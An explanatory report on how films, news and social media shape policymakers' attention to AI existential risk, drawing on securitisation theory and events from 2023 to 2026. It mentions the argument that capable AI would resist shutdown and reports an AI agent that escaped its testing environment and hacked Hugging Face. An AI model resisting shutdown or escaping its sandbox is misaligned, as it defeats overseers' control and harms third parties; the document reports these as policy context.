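# How popular culture and media shape policymakers' attention to AI existential risk

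## What does it mean to say that culture shapes policy on AI risk?

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and a small academic literature. Since 2023, heads of government, legislators and the chief executives of AI companies have discussed it publicly. Journalists and campaigners often credit part of that change to popular culture (films, series, songs, games and books for a general audience) and to the news stories and viral posts that accompany it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what it means to say that culture "shapes" policy.

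People who take the risk seriously worry that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train such a system rather than write its goals line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what goals it has learned. They argue that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal, and that people would then face an opponent that plans better than they do. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' project to Russian roulette.

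Others think this is science fiction presented as scholarship. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the argument famous, never explains how a superintelligence would arise. Grba also sees no reason why software that optimises for a preset goal should make domination its purpose, and he objects that the field prefers speculative dangers to calamities for which there is plenty of data. The objection about domination is partly mistaken, since the argument only needs the software to seek control as a means to its goal. The objection about origins is harder to answer, though it was probably stronger before the leading models began writing code for their own developers.

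### Who is talking to whom

Officials hear about AI risk through two kinds of channels. Non-elite media, meaning entertainment, mass news and social media, address the general public. Expert reports, testimony, private briefings and lobbying address officials directly. The distinction matters when judging what influenced a policy. If a minister changes course because of a briefing from her own scientists, a film released the same month should not get the credit.

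The separation is also hard to maintain in real cases. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in a thread on X. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that the thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours. The thread was social media, but its author was an expert with inside knowledge, the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then said on the daytime talk show The View that he had read the whole thread and that it reminded him of the odds of destruction Elon Musk had once quoted on Cruz's own podcast. The musician Sheryl Crow posted about the thread on Instagram.

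The thread counts as non-elite media if we classify it by channel, but that doesn't explain why Cruz paid attention to it. He may have done so because the author had helped to build the systems in question, in which case the author's expertise mattered and X was only how the warning reached him. Or he may have paid attention because millions of voters had seen the thread. A screenwriter's warning with the same reach would help to tell these explanations apart, but there was no such comparison in September 2026.

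### Two causal routes

The longer of the two routes is indirect and passes through the public. It has four links, and researchers measure each differently.

1. Exposure raises public concern, which is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked. The cleanest test is an experiment: researchers show a film to a random half of a group, show the other half something neutral, and compare the answers.
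2. Concern raises salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the problems people think most important. Pollsters ask people to name or rank those problems, and researchers look for a change in rank that follows a change in worry.
3. Salience raises policymakers' attention, meaning observable engagement such as speeches, hearings, questions and bills introduced. All of these leave records, so researchers can count them and check whether the counts rise after the issue's rank does, or before.
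4. Attention leads to policy action: a binding or funded decision, such as a law, an executive order, a treaty or a new agency. Such decisions are too few for much counting. Researchers mostly fall back on process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step of the claim predicts.

In the direct route, an official watches a film or reads a book or article and acts differently as a result, without the public being involved. Polls can't detect this effect, so the evidence comes from diaries, memoirs, staff recollections, and drafts of the decision from before and after the official saw the film. Cruz reading Coxon's thread is a small example of the first step, in which an official encounters the work. The second step, a change in what the official does, is much harder to show, partly because an official who says a film changed his mind may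 just be telling a good story.

Solid evidence for one link in the chain from culture to policy does not establish the others, as American polls from autumn 2026 show. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing "too fast", as AP reported. Yet in late October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling. These results are compatible, because people can worry about AI and still vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

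*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This figure does not show how AI existential risk ranked in the election, because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about her electricity bill would give the same answer as a voter afraid of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that a fair share of the concern was about land, water and power.

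Policymakers' attention can also fail to lead to action, as it did after Coxon's post. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) found dozens of members of Congress calling for urgent action within days of the post, while the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers gave no sign that they considered the issue pressing.

Even where every link holds, the effects shrink along the way, because they multiply. Take some invented numbers. A film raises concern by 10 percentage points among those who see it, and one adult in ten sees it, so national concern rises by 1 point. Suppose that each point of concern adds a fifth of a point to the share of people who name AI as the country's top problem. The film has then moved that share by 0.2 points, and an ordinary poll has a margin of error of about 3. A striking result in the laboratory is entirely compatible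 with no visible effect on a legislature. (The reverse also holds: a film that leaves the public cold could still matter if the right person watched it.)

Another mistake is to overlook a confounder, a third factor that drives both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, several such incidents had prompted calls for tighter rules. Those incidents could have made the public more willing to share a warning and legislators more willing to write a bill. If the warning came first, it would look like the cause of the bill, even if legislators would have written the bill without it.

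### Agenda-setting and framing

Media researchers use two terms for what coverage might do along these routes. The first, agenda-setting, means that coverage of an issue raises its rank among the public's or politicians' priorities. Coxon's thread is a plausible AI example. The Straits Times reported that it drew a broader response than earlier warnings from staff at the same companies, and the response included lawmakers who seldom press hard on AI. If the coverage brought those lawmakers in, that was agenda-setting, even if none of them changed their opinion about AI and the issue rose among their priorities for only a week.

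Framing is presenting an issue so that one cause, danger or remedy stands out. The Terminator films, in which a military AI called Skynet turns on humanity, can frame AI risk in ways that favour nearly opposite policies. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asking how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". In Work's frame, the danger is a rival's machine, and the natural remedy is to build faster. BBC's *AI threats* describes a British television presenter who, while interviewing a researcher about extinction, admitted that he thought of the Terminator and Skynet. In that frame, the danger is the machine itself, whoever owns it, and the natural remedy is restraint. We therefore can't infer which policy a film leads officials to favour just from knowing that it is famous, or even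 that they have it in mind.

Presenting AI as a threat to humanity's survival is a special kind of framing. Security scholars have their own theory, securitisation, of how people come to accept such a claim.

### Vocabulary, concern and decisions

"Culture shapes AI policy" can mean that culture supplies the words and images people use to describe AI, that it makes people more worried about AI, or that it changes what governments decide. Writers often switch between these meanings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

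Popular culture almost undeniably supplies some of the vocabulary for discussing AI risk. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of a lethal machine whose reasoning nobody can see into. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind a well-known 2023 warning about AI, illustrated one of its disaster scenarios with Pixar's WALL-E, in which humans depend so heavily on robots that they can barely stand. The political scientist Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come easily to mind, and that experts and citizens alike turn to fiction because history contains almost no cases of a new technology ending the world.

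In this explanation, the experts are already worried about AI before they use the film to make themselves understood. A reference to Skynet in a speech may therefore be a result of concern rather than a cause of it. Similarly, opponents of Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme nicknamed it "Star Wars" after he had announced it.

Still, vocabulary can matter even when it frightens no one. Reynolds fears that talk of Terminators distracts defence officials from the duller systems that already help to process intelligence and choose targets. Grba argues that science fiction formed the imaginations of several generations of scientists and engineers. If so, fiction might also reach officials through the experts who brief them, which is a different route from the two above. That would make the influence of culture hard to separate from that of expertise. The idea is also very hard to test,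 since almost everybody in computing grew up with the same films.

A claim that culture raised concern about AI needs evidence that concern changed. The 64% in the AP-NORC poll shows that many Americans were uneasy about the pace of AI in September 2026. It does not show that a film, a song or a post caused their unease, or that they were thinking of extinction.

Claims that culture influenced a policy decision tend to have the least evidence, even though they need the most. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to work on the same legislation. The article probably means the bill that Cruz was drafting with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers'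 safety warnings*, Thune had told Reuters in late July, more than a month before the post, that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". The post therefore cannot have started the bill, though it may have sped it up or made it stricter. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, acknowledged that the case for his own bill predated the post when he called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing it.

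### From 2023 to the end of 2026

Public debate about AI risk grew rapidly in March 2023, when an open letter signed by Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and days later the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Political support for such measures then weakened somewhat. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill on catastrophic risks from large models in September 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025.

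The pace picked up again in 2026. In March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework covering children, electricity costs, intellectual property and censorship. In June Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face disclosure followed in July and Coxon's post in September. The day after the post, Newsom's office announced that he had signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, which the legislature had already passed. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Trump signed an AI safety accord with six technology executives. The accord is voluntary, so of these events only the California law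 amounts to policy action. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and members of both parties founded a House caucus on AI safety and innovation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December lawmakers still had no consensus on what a federal law should contain, AP reported. That same week a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

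## How does an issue come to be treated as a threat to survival?

Governments can do things in the name of survival that people would not otherwise tolerate. They conscript citizens, seize property and censor newspapers, often with public support. A government that halted all frontier AI development, as Irreplaceable advocates, would probably need some of the same tolerance. Securitisation theory is an attempt to explain where that tolerance comes from.

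Its main founders, Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and academics still call their approach the Copenhagen School. They developed it during a dispute about what "security" should cover. Many researchers in the 1980s wanted to add poverty, pollution and human rights to the traditional concern with armies. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that these researchers still assumed, as the traditionalists did, that security is good and more of it is better.

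Wæver proposed treating security as a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that perform an action rather than describe one. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. Similarly, an official who calls a development a security matter changes its status and claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, turned this idea into a method for telling securitisation apart from ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes their scale, which starts with issues that hardly anyone in politics cares about. Political issues, which governments debate and fund under the usual rules, are in the middle. Securitised issues, which people accept as so urgent that the usual rules no longer apply, are at the far end. An issue can move in either direction. Road accidents kill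 many more people each year than terrorists do, but since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

### The parts of a securitisation

On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy told Americans in a television address that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The address contains nearly all the elements the theory describes.

Kennedy was the securitising actor, the person who declares that something faces a threat to its survival. Securitising actors are usually ministers, governments or other elites, because audiences are more likely to believe people with authority. The definition also allows for a campaigner or a film director, but audiences are less likely to believe them.

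The referent object is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. The audience must recognise its claim to survival. Kennedy named the United States and the rest of the Americas. Other speakers have named a national identity, an industry, a species or the planet's climate.

An existential threat is a danger that would make other questions pointless if nobody dealt with it first. Wæver's test is whether the danger could "alter the premises for all other questions". A country that has lost its independence no longer decides its own school budget, so defending its independence comes before the budget. What counts as existential depends on the referent object, which is the thing under threat. Bankruptcy, for example, can end a company without doing much harm to the economy around it.

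The audience is the people who have to accept the claim. Until they accept it, the speaker has only made a securitising move, a statement or image that presents the issue as a threat to survival. Kennedy needed support from voters, Congress and allied governments, and the Organization of American States backed him the next day.

Exceptional measures are steps that break the rules that normally bind a government. Kennedy, for example, ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. His officials called this a "quarantine", since a blockade is an act of war.

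*Security* also lists conditions that help a move succeed. The speech should follow a familiar plot, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should have standing with the audience, and the alleged threat should resemble things people already fear, such as tanks at a border. Films and news can plausibly affect which plots an audience finds familiar and what it fears. They can do less for a speaker's standing, although a sympathetic documentary might help.

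Securitising moves can also fail. Wæver compares the speaker to a gambler who raises the bet, because a government that declares an emergency risks its prestige on the outcome. For decades the communist governments of Eastern Europe treated dissent as a threat to the survival of the system. In the final crisis of 1989, nobody in the ruling elites wanted to issue the usual call to order, and the threat of force stopped working. Wæver adds that small states, such as Finland in its dealings with the Soviet Union, often avoid calling something a security problem if they can't do anything about it. The same caution could lead a government to keep quiet about a danger to all of humanity if it has no remedy.

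### Acceptance and truth

Securitisation theory explains why people accept that something threatens their survival, but it does not address whether they are right. If astronomers found an asteroid that would kill everyone on Earth and no government believed them, the asteroid would be a real threat that had not been securitised. People can also accept an emergency that their leaders have invented.

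Acceptance of an issue as a threat to survival also doesn't track the size of the danger very well. *Emergency measures*, an article comparing the politics of terrorism and climate change, calls it a puzzle that governments gave Islamist terrorism so much higher priority, given how few people it has killed compared with the harm from climate change. One possible reason is that terrorism, unlike climate change, involves identifiable people who intend harm.

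A cultural explanation of policy, which relies on evidence about audiences, can't settle whether AI could end humanity. Legislators who believe it could may be right or wrong, whether or not films helped to convince them. Whether the danger exists is a question for people who study AI systems.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

In 1995 Wæver doubted that the language of security could work for anything much larger than a state. He argued that people had developed the concept by talking about states, and that no comparable tradition existed for individuals or the world. Humanity also has no government to speak for it. Wæver made a similar point about societies, which are "only there to be spoken for" by whoever claims to represent them.

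In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) note that the Copenhagen School had expected most securitisation to happen between states and similar groups. This was because such groups easily present one another as threats, while a speaker who warns of a danger to the whole world struggles to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver thought this view left out something important between the levels of the state and the whole planet. Their term macrosecuritisation covers cases in which the referent object (the thing said to be threatened) is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity as a whole.

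The Cold War is the usual example. Each side presented the other as a threat to an entire way of life, and governments then treated local decisions as part of that struggle. In *Greenland in Arctic Security*, Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad trace how the effects spread to other places and other areas of policy, and how the referent object (the thing said to be under threat) changed along the way. In 1953, for instance, the Danish authorities moved Inughuit families in northern Greenland to make room for the American air base at Thule. The base was there to protect the West, but for those families the threat was the relocation.

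The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why dangers to humanity as a whole are so seldom treated this way. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, describe his 2020 article as one of the first systematic attempts to connect security theory with existential risk. Sears compared national security, which protects states, with human security, which protects individuals, and argued that researchers lacked a framework for threats to the survival of the species. He proposed "existential security", which applies the Copenhagen School's logic to humanity instead of the state.

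Sears argues that states have mostly failed to securitise such threats because of rivalry between great powers. These states are best able to remove the danger, but they compete with each other, and a technology that could destroy everyone may give an advantage to whoever has it first. Each government therefore has a reason to see its rival's possession of the technology as the threat, rather than the technology itself. Governments that see it this way give more weight to the danger to their nation than to the danger to humanity.

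The attempt to control the atomic bomb in 1946 fits this explanation well. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a very clear securitising move on behalf of humanity. He proposed that an international authority should control dangerous atomic work, and said that the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments could accept that atomic weapons were terrible and still disagree, because each feared what the other would do during the transition. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

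Rival powers sometimes agree to ban dangerous weapons. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of them. But President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they had little military use, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme after signing. The convention suggests that great powers can agree to protect humanity when they expect to lose little by it. That condition is hard to meet for AI, because governments hope it will make them richer and stronger.

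If Sears is right, a film could convince most of a country's voters that a technology endangers everyone without persuading their government to give it up, because the government would be concerned about rival countries.

Hobson and Corry welcome Sears's attempt to make the field's assumptions explicit, but they think his proposal has dangers of its own. To speak for "humanity", they argue, hides large differences in who creates extreme risks and who is exposed to them, and past governments have committed a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. They also doubt that a way of speaking which grew up around the sovereign state will work on a planetary scale without bringing the state's habits along. In the worst case, a global security elite would pursue the interests of powerful countries and call them the interests of mankind. They point to Bostrom's "vulnerable world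 hypothesis", which they read as leading towards worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. (They object, too, to treating uncertain risks as if they were looming threats, a distinction that matters for AI in particular.)

The complaint about differences has less force against the danger of literal extinction, which would kill everyone, than against the remedy, since a ban on a profitable technology would make some countries give up much more than others. The worry about power also seems right, because any body that could reliably stop everyone in the world from building something would itself be dangerous if it were set up or run badly. Still, Hobson and Corry do not show that less ambitious arrangements would be enough, and leaving the matter to national security has drawbacks too, as Baruch's failure illustrates.

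### Where films, songs and news fit

A theory about speeches by people in authority has no obvious place for a film. Wæver's 1995 essay does discuss television, but as a means of defence rather than a way of raising the alarm. As Denmark became more closely tied to the European Union, television showed Danish viewers numerous programmes about "Danishness", which Wæver read as a society using culture to defend its identity.

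Later scholars wanted to give culture a larger role. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that the theory focuses too narrowly on what dominant actors say and on the moment when they intervene. If people come to fear something gradually over twenty years, an analyst who starts with the president's speech will miss most of the process. In 2003 Michael Williams argued that a theory limited to words could not easily explain politics conducted largely through television. Lene Hansen, who studied the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad in a 2011 article, agreed that images matter but emphasised their ambiguity. An image can shock people at once and cross borders without translation, but it rarely specifies a policy, so people have to do that in words.

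In securitisation theory, a cultural work might do at least three things: make the securitising move itself, prepare an audience for someone else's move, or supply an image that makes a later speech easier to believe. Nuclear weapons offer an example of each.

Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement of 1964 comes close to making the move itself. A small girl counts the petals of a flower, a countdown begins, and a nuclear explosion fills the screen. The referent object and the threat are both obvious within a minute. Johnson's own voice then explains the stakes, and an announcer asks viewers to vote for Johnson. Without those words the advertisement would have contained a threat and no remedy, which supports Hansen's point. Even with them, the only remedy was a vote, an ordinary measure in democratic politics. The advertisement also came from a sitting president's campaign, which gave it an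 authority that a commercial studio would have lacked with the same pictures.

*On the Beach*, Stanley Kramer's 1959 film, is a better example of a work that might prepare an audience. After a nuclear war, the last survivors wait in Australia for the radiation to reach them. The characters have no policy to propose, because the war has already happened. A viewer might nevertheless find it easier afterward to imagine that a war could kill everyone, and a politician who later asked for limits on nuclear weapons would have less need to explain the danger. However, many viewers already knew about fallout from news of weapons tests, and the film may have drawn people who were already worried. Most songs about the end of the world might prepare an audience in the same way, since a song has little room for a remedy. Nena's "99 Luftballons" (1983), in which a flight of balloons sets off a war, presents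 a vivid threat without proposing a way to prevent it.

Third, culture may supply an image that someone in authority later uses. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, warned that proof of Iraq's nuclear ambitions might come as a mushroom cloud. Her audience had long known the image from newsreels and films, though popular culture was only partly responsible for this, since governments had filmed the original explosions. Congress authorised the use of force the following month. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so the image helped to make a false claim vivid. It is less clear whether the image changed any votes. Congress voted about a year after the attacks of September 2001, and President George W. Bush might well have won his majority without it.

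These examples also show that the same image can support opposing policies. The mushroom cloud helped Johnson argue for restraint and Bush argue for war. Similarly, the Terminator can represent a rival's weapon or the machine itself. A familiar image can also make a speech harder to believe if the audience associates it with entertainment and concludes that films have influenced the speaker too much.

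News differs from fiction in that journalists carry other people's securitising moves to the audience. Broadcasters relayed Kennedy's warning to the public and added little to it. In other cases, reporters decide whose warning deserves attention, which helps determine who counts as an authority. Front-page coverage gives a scientist more standing, at least briefly, than publication in a journal does.

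### What counts as acceptance?

All of these roles depend on an audience, which is probably the least developed part of the theory. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". In the 1998 version, the audience also has to agree. If a declaration is enough, popular culture matters only if it reaches the people who make declarations, but it has much more opportunity to influence the outcome if the public has to agree. Stritzel (2007) complains that researchers have applied the theory in contradictory ways, and this ambiguity about the audience's role is a likely cause.

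"Acceptance" could mean that people tell pollsters they are afraid, that they fail to protest, or that a parliament votes for emergency powers. In 2005, Thierry Balzacq distinguished moral support, a general feeling among the public that a measure is justified, from formal support, a decision by the body that can authorise it, such as a parliament or the UN Security Council. A government that wants to go to war would like both, but it may need only formal support. A film that wins moral support for a measure therefore has a real effect, but the measure may still fail in committee.

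Sometimes the audience that matters is a handful of officials. Kennedy and his advisers learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and argued in secret for nearly a week. By the time he spoke on television, they had already chosen the quarantine. The public could not have accepted a threat it had not heard about, so on this view the decisive audience was Kennedy and his advisers. A defender of the theory can reply that Kennedy still needed the country and its allies to support the quarantine once it began, and that his advisers considered this when they chose it. That seems fair, but it means an analyst has to name the audience for each stage of a decision, because a film could matter at one stage but not the next.

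Analysts also risk circular reasoning. They may see that a government took drastic measures, infer that the audience accepted the threat, and then use that acceptance to explain the measures. Wæver admits something close to this when he says that we can only see with hindsight how much legitimacy a person had when claiming to speak for society. The account in the 1998 book partly avoids the problem, because a claim can succeed without the government adopting emergency measures. The claim only has to gain enough support that such measures could be justified, so people can accept a threat while their government does nothing. But this makes success harder to observe, because nobody can directly see what a government could have justified. Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which audience they mean and what would count as its refusal.

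Another objection is that a focus on powerful speakers helps to silence those most exposed to danger. Hansen argued this in 2000, as Critical Legal Thinking recounts, about women for whom speaking out is itself unsafe. Fiction may have an advantage here, because a novelist can give a voice to people whom officials don't hear, including people not yet born. But the novelist still speaks for them by choosing what they say.

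### Is securitisation a good idea?

The theory's founders did not mean it as a guide for campaigners. Wæver preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, an aim he summed up as "less security, more politics". His main example was détente, the easing of tension between East and West in the 1970s. West German leaders such as Willy Brandt reassured the communist governments that nobody was about to overthrow them, which left those governments with fewer excuses for treating every contact with the West as a threat. Wæver thinks this helped to soften those societies before 1989, though he does not claim it caused that year's revolutions.

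He made a similar case against "environmental security". Buzan acknowledged that the label attracts attention and money. But security language grew out of conflicts between opponents who intend each other harm, and pollution is mostly a by-product of things people want. The label encourages people to look for a foreign enemy when their own factories may be the cause. It also gives the leading role to the state, and sometimes to the army, when many environmental problems require millions of producers and consumers to change what they do. Buzan thought it might be better in the long run to make them pay for the damage.

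Critics reply that some dangers are too serious for ordinary politics, which is slow and tends to favour whoever profits from delay. Several have said this about climate change. The argument is partly persuasive, but it depends on emergency powers being used against the danger that justified them. Wæver's East European examples show that rulers can use such powers to protect themselves.

Rita Floyd has tried to settle such disputes with principles adapted from the ethics of war. In *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that only some justified securitisations are morally required. Elsewhere she considers whether a state never has a duty to securitise, has one when securitisation is necessary to achieve a just cause, or has one whenever securitisation is the best option. She favours the second position. It is difficult to apply because people usually disagree about whether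 ordinary measures have failed until it is rather late. Floyd's approach also requires a judgement about whether the threat is real, which the Copenhagen School deliberately leaves out of its theory.

Wæver's position was less absolute than his slogan. At the end of the 1995 essay, he accepts that securitisation may sometimes seem necessary and imagines supporting it to keep Europe from returning to rivalry and war.

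In *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, Kivimäki (2025) objects that the debate offers no positive alternative. People either securitise an existential threat or decline to, and declining can look like indifference. He proposes "peacification", which would treat such a threat as a problem of peace instead of security. Brandt's policy towards the East is perhaps the nearest historical model. The idea suits dangers that come from rivalry, such as the one Baruch faced in 1946, when both governments had reason to fear the bomb and neither trusted the other enough to go first. It would help less against an asteroid, or any other danger that would remain after the rivals made peace.

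## Has AI been accepted as a threat to humanity?

The two open letters of spring 2023 were securitising moves on behalf of all humanity.

In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented.

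In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The pause letter is the more complete securitising move because it follows the whole plot that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe, including a way out. That way out was exceptional, since governments would have forbidden companies to do work that was legal. The sentence on extinction names a danger but no measure against it, so people could sign it whether they wanted a worldwide ban or a larger research budget. This probably helped it attract company heads. Politicians also chose to quote it rather than the letter.

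### Who repeated the warning

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament. She then asked members to finish the AI Act, a law already under negotiation, and proposed a panel of experts modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change. She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the technology may kill everyone.

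Nine days later the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden (2023), used the same sentence in his *speech to the UN General Assembly* to answer people who thought such warnings belonged in science fiction, pointing out that hundreds of experts had signed it. He treated the association with fiction as an obstacle to taking the warnings seriously.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the sentence too, in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. The Herald reported that he said humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", but that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". This suggests he saw AI as a less urgent threat than Kennedy saw in the missiles in Cuba. Sunak's remedy was an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

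The following week, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reproduces the text, which opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and commits the signatories to cooperate on evaluating the risks. In *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, Chace thought the summit's lasting legacy was that national leaders had broken a taboo by talking about existential risk in public. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres later spoke of an "existential threat" from runaway AI development.

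The letters were not the only cause of this. Britain's National AI Strategy had said in 2021 that the government took the long-term risk of misaligned general AI seriously. On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement appeared, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting already mentioned "existential threats". The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March, then addressed Sunak directly before the summit in *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023), which reminded him of the letter. Because Sunak also heard the warning from experts and executives in person, nobody can say how much the public letters added.

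Other experts rejected the claim outright. PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good' says expert-signed open letter* describes a British counter-letter whose signatories stated that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". Some who accepted the danger complained that governments were doing too little. *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* (Mukherjee, 2023) reports that, shortly before the Bletchley summit, leading researchers asked governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports that, by May 2024, a group of leading AI scientists judged progress since the summit insufficient.

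### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

A politician can repeat a warning about extinction without asking for emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of the United States, is the most detailed attempt to distinguish these ways of talking about AI.

They distinguish three ways of presenting a problem. Threat-based language describes something that is about to harm us directly, often because an enemy intends it, and justifies the government acting in secret or without the usual constraints. An official uses it when saying that China will use AI to defeat America. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. An official uses it when saying that a model might help somebody make a pathogen, and that companies should test for this before release. In ordinary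 politics, people weigh one good against another, as when legislators argue about whether those tests would cost start-ups too much.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 speech acts (reports, orders and public statements) from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" or "adversary", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes occurred together. They took some codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first reading.

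"Security" was the most frequent code, followed by "risk" with 1,135 uses. "Threat" had only 383 uses and "adversary" had 255. The table gives the main counts.

| Code | Times applied | Together with "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Militarisation | 575 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
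| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Protection | 388 | 27 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Impact | 293 | 45 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Benefit | not listed | 40 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Writers who worried about catastrophe tended to discuss rules, while those who worried about an enemy tended to discuss armed forces. "Catastrophic" appears with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarisation". "Adversary" appears with "militarisation" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

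Government texts used both kinds of language. In Biden's 2023 executive order, 20.32% of the codings were "regulation" and 1.60% were "militarisation". In the text from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to study the technology's military importance, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. That text also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think each body's mandate explains much of this difference. They also suggest that Trump's first administration leaned towards threats and Biden's towards risks, but they call the evidence inconclusive. Two of the 25 texts, including a State Department text from September 2024, contained no security language.

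Most of the technical and scientific texts treated humanity as the thing to protect, though a few, such as the conservative policy agenda Project 2025, treated AI as a contest with China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat-based because it names extinction and, in their reading, calls for urgent action. This is debatable, since the statement uses the phrase "mitigating the risk" and doesn't call for breaking any rules. They classify three statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, as risk-based, although these also warn of "catastrophic or even existential risks".

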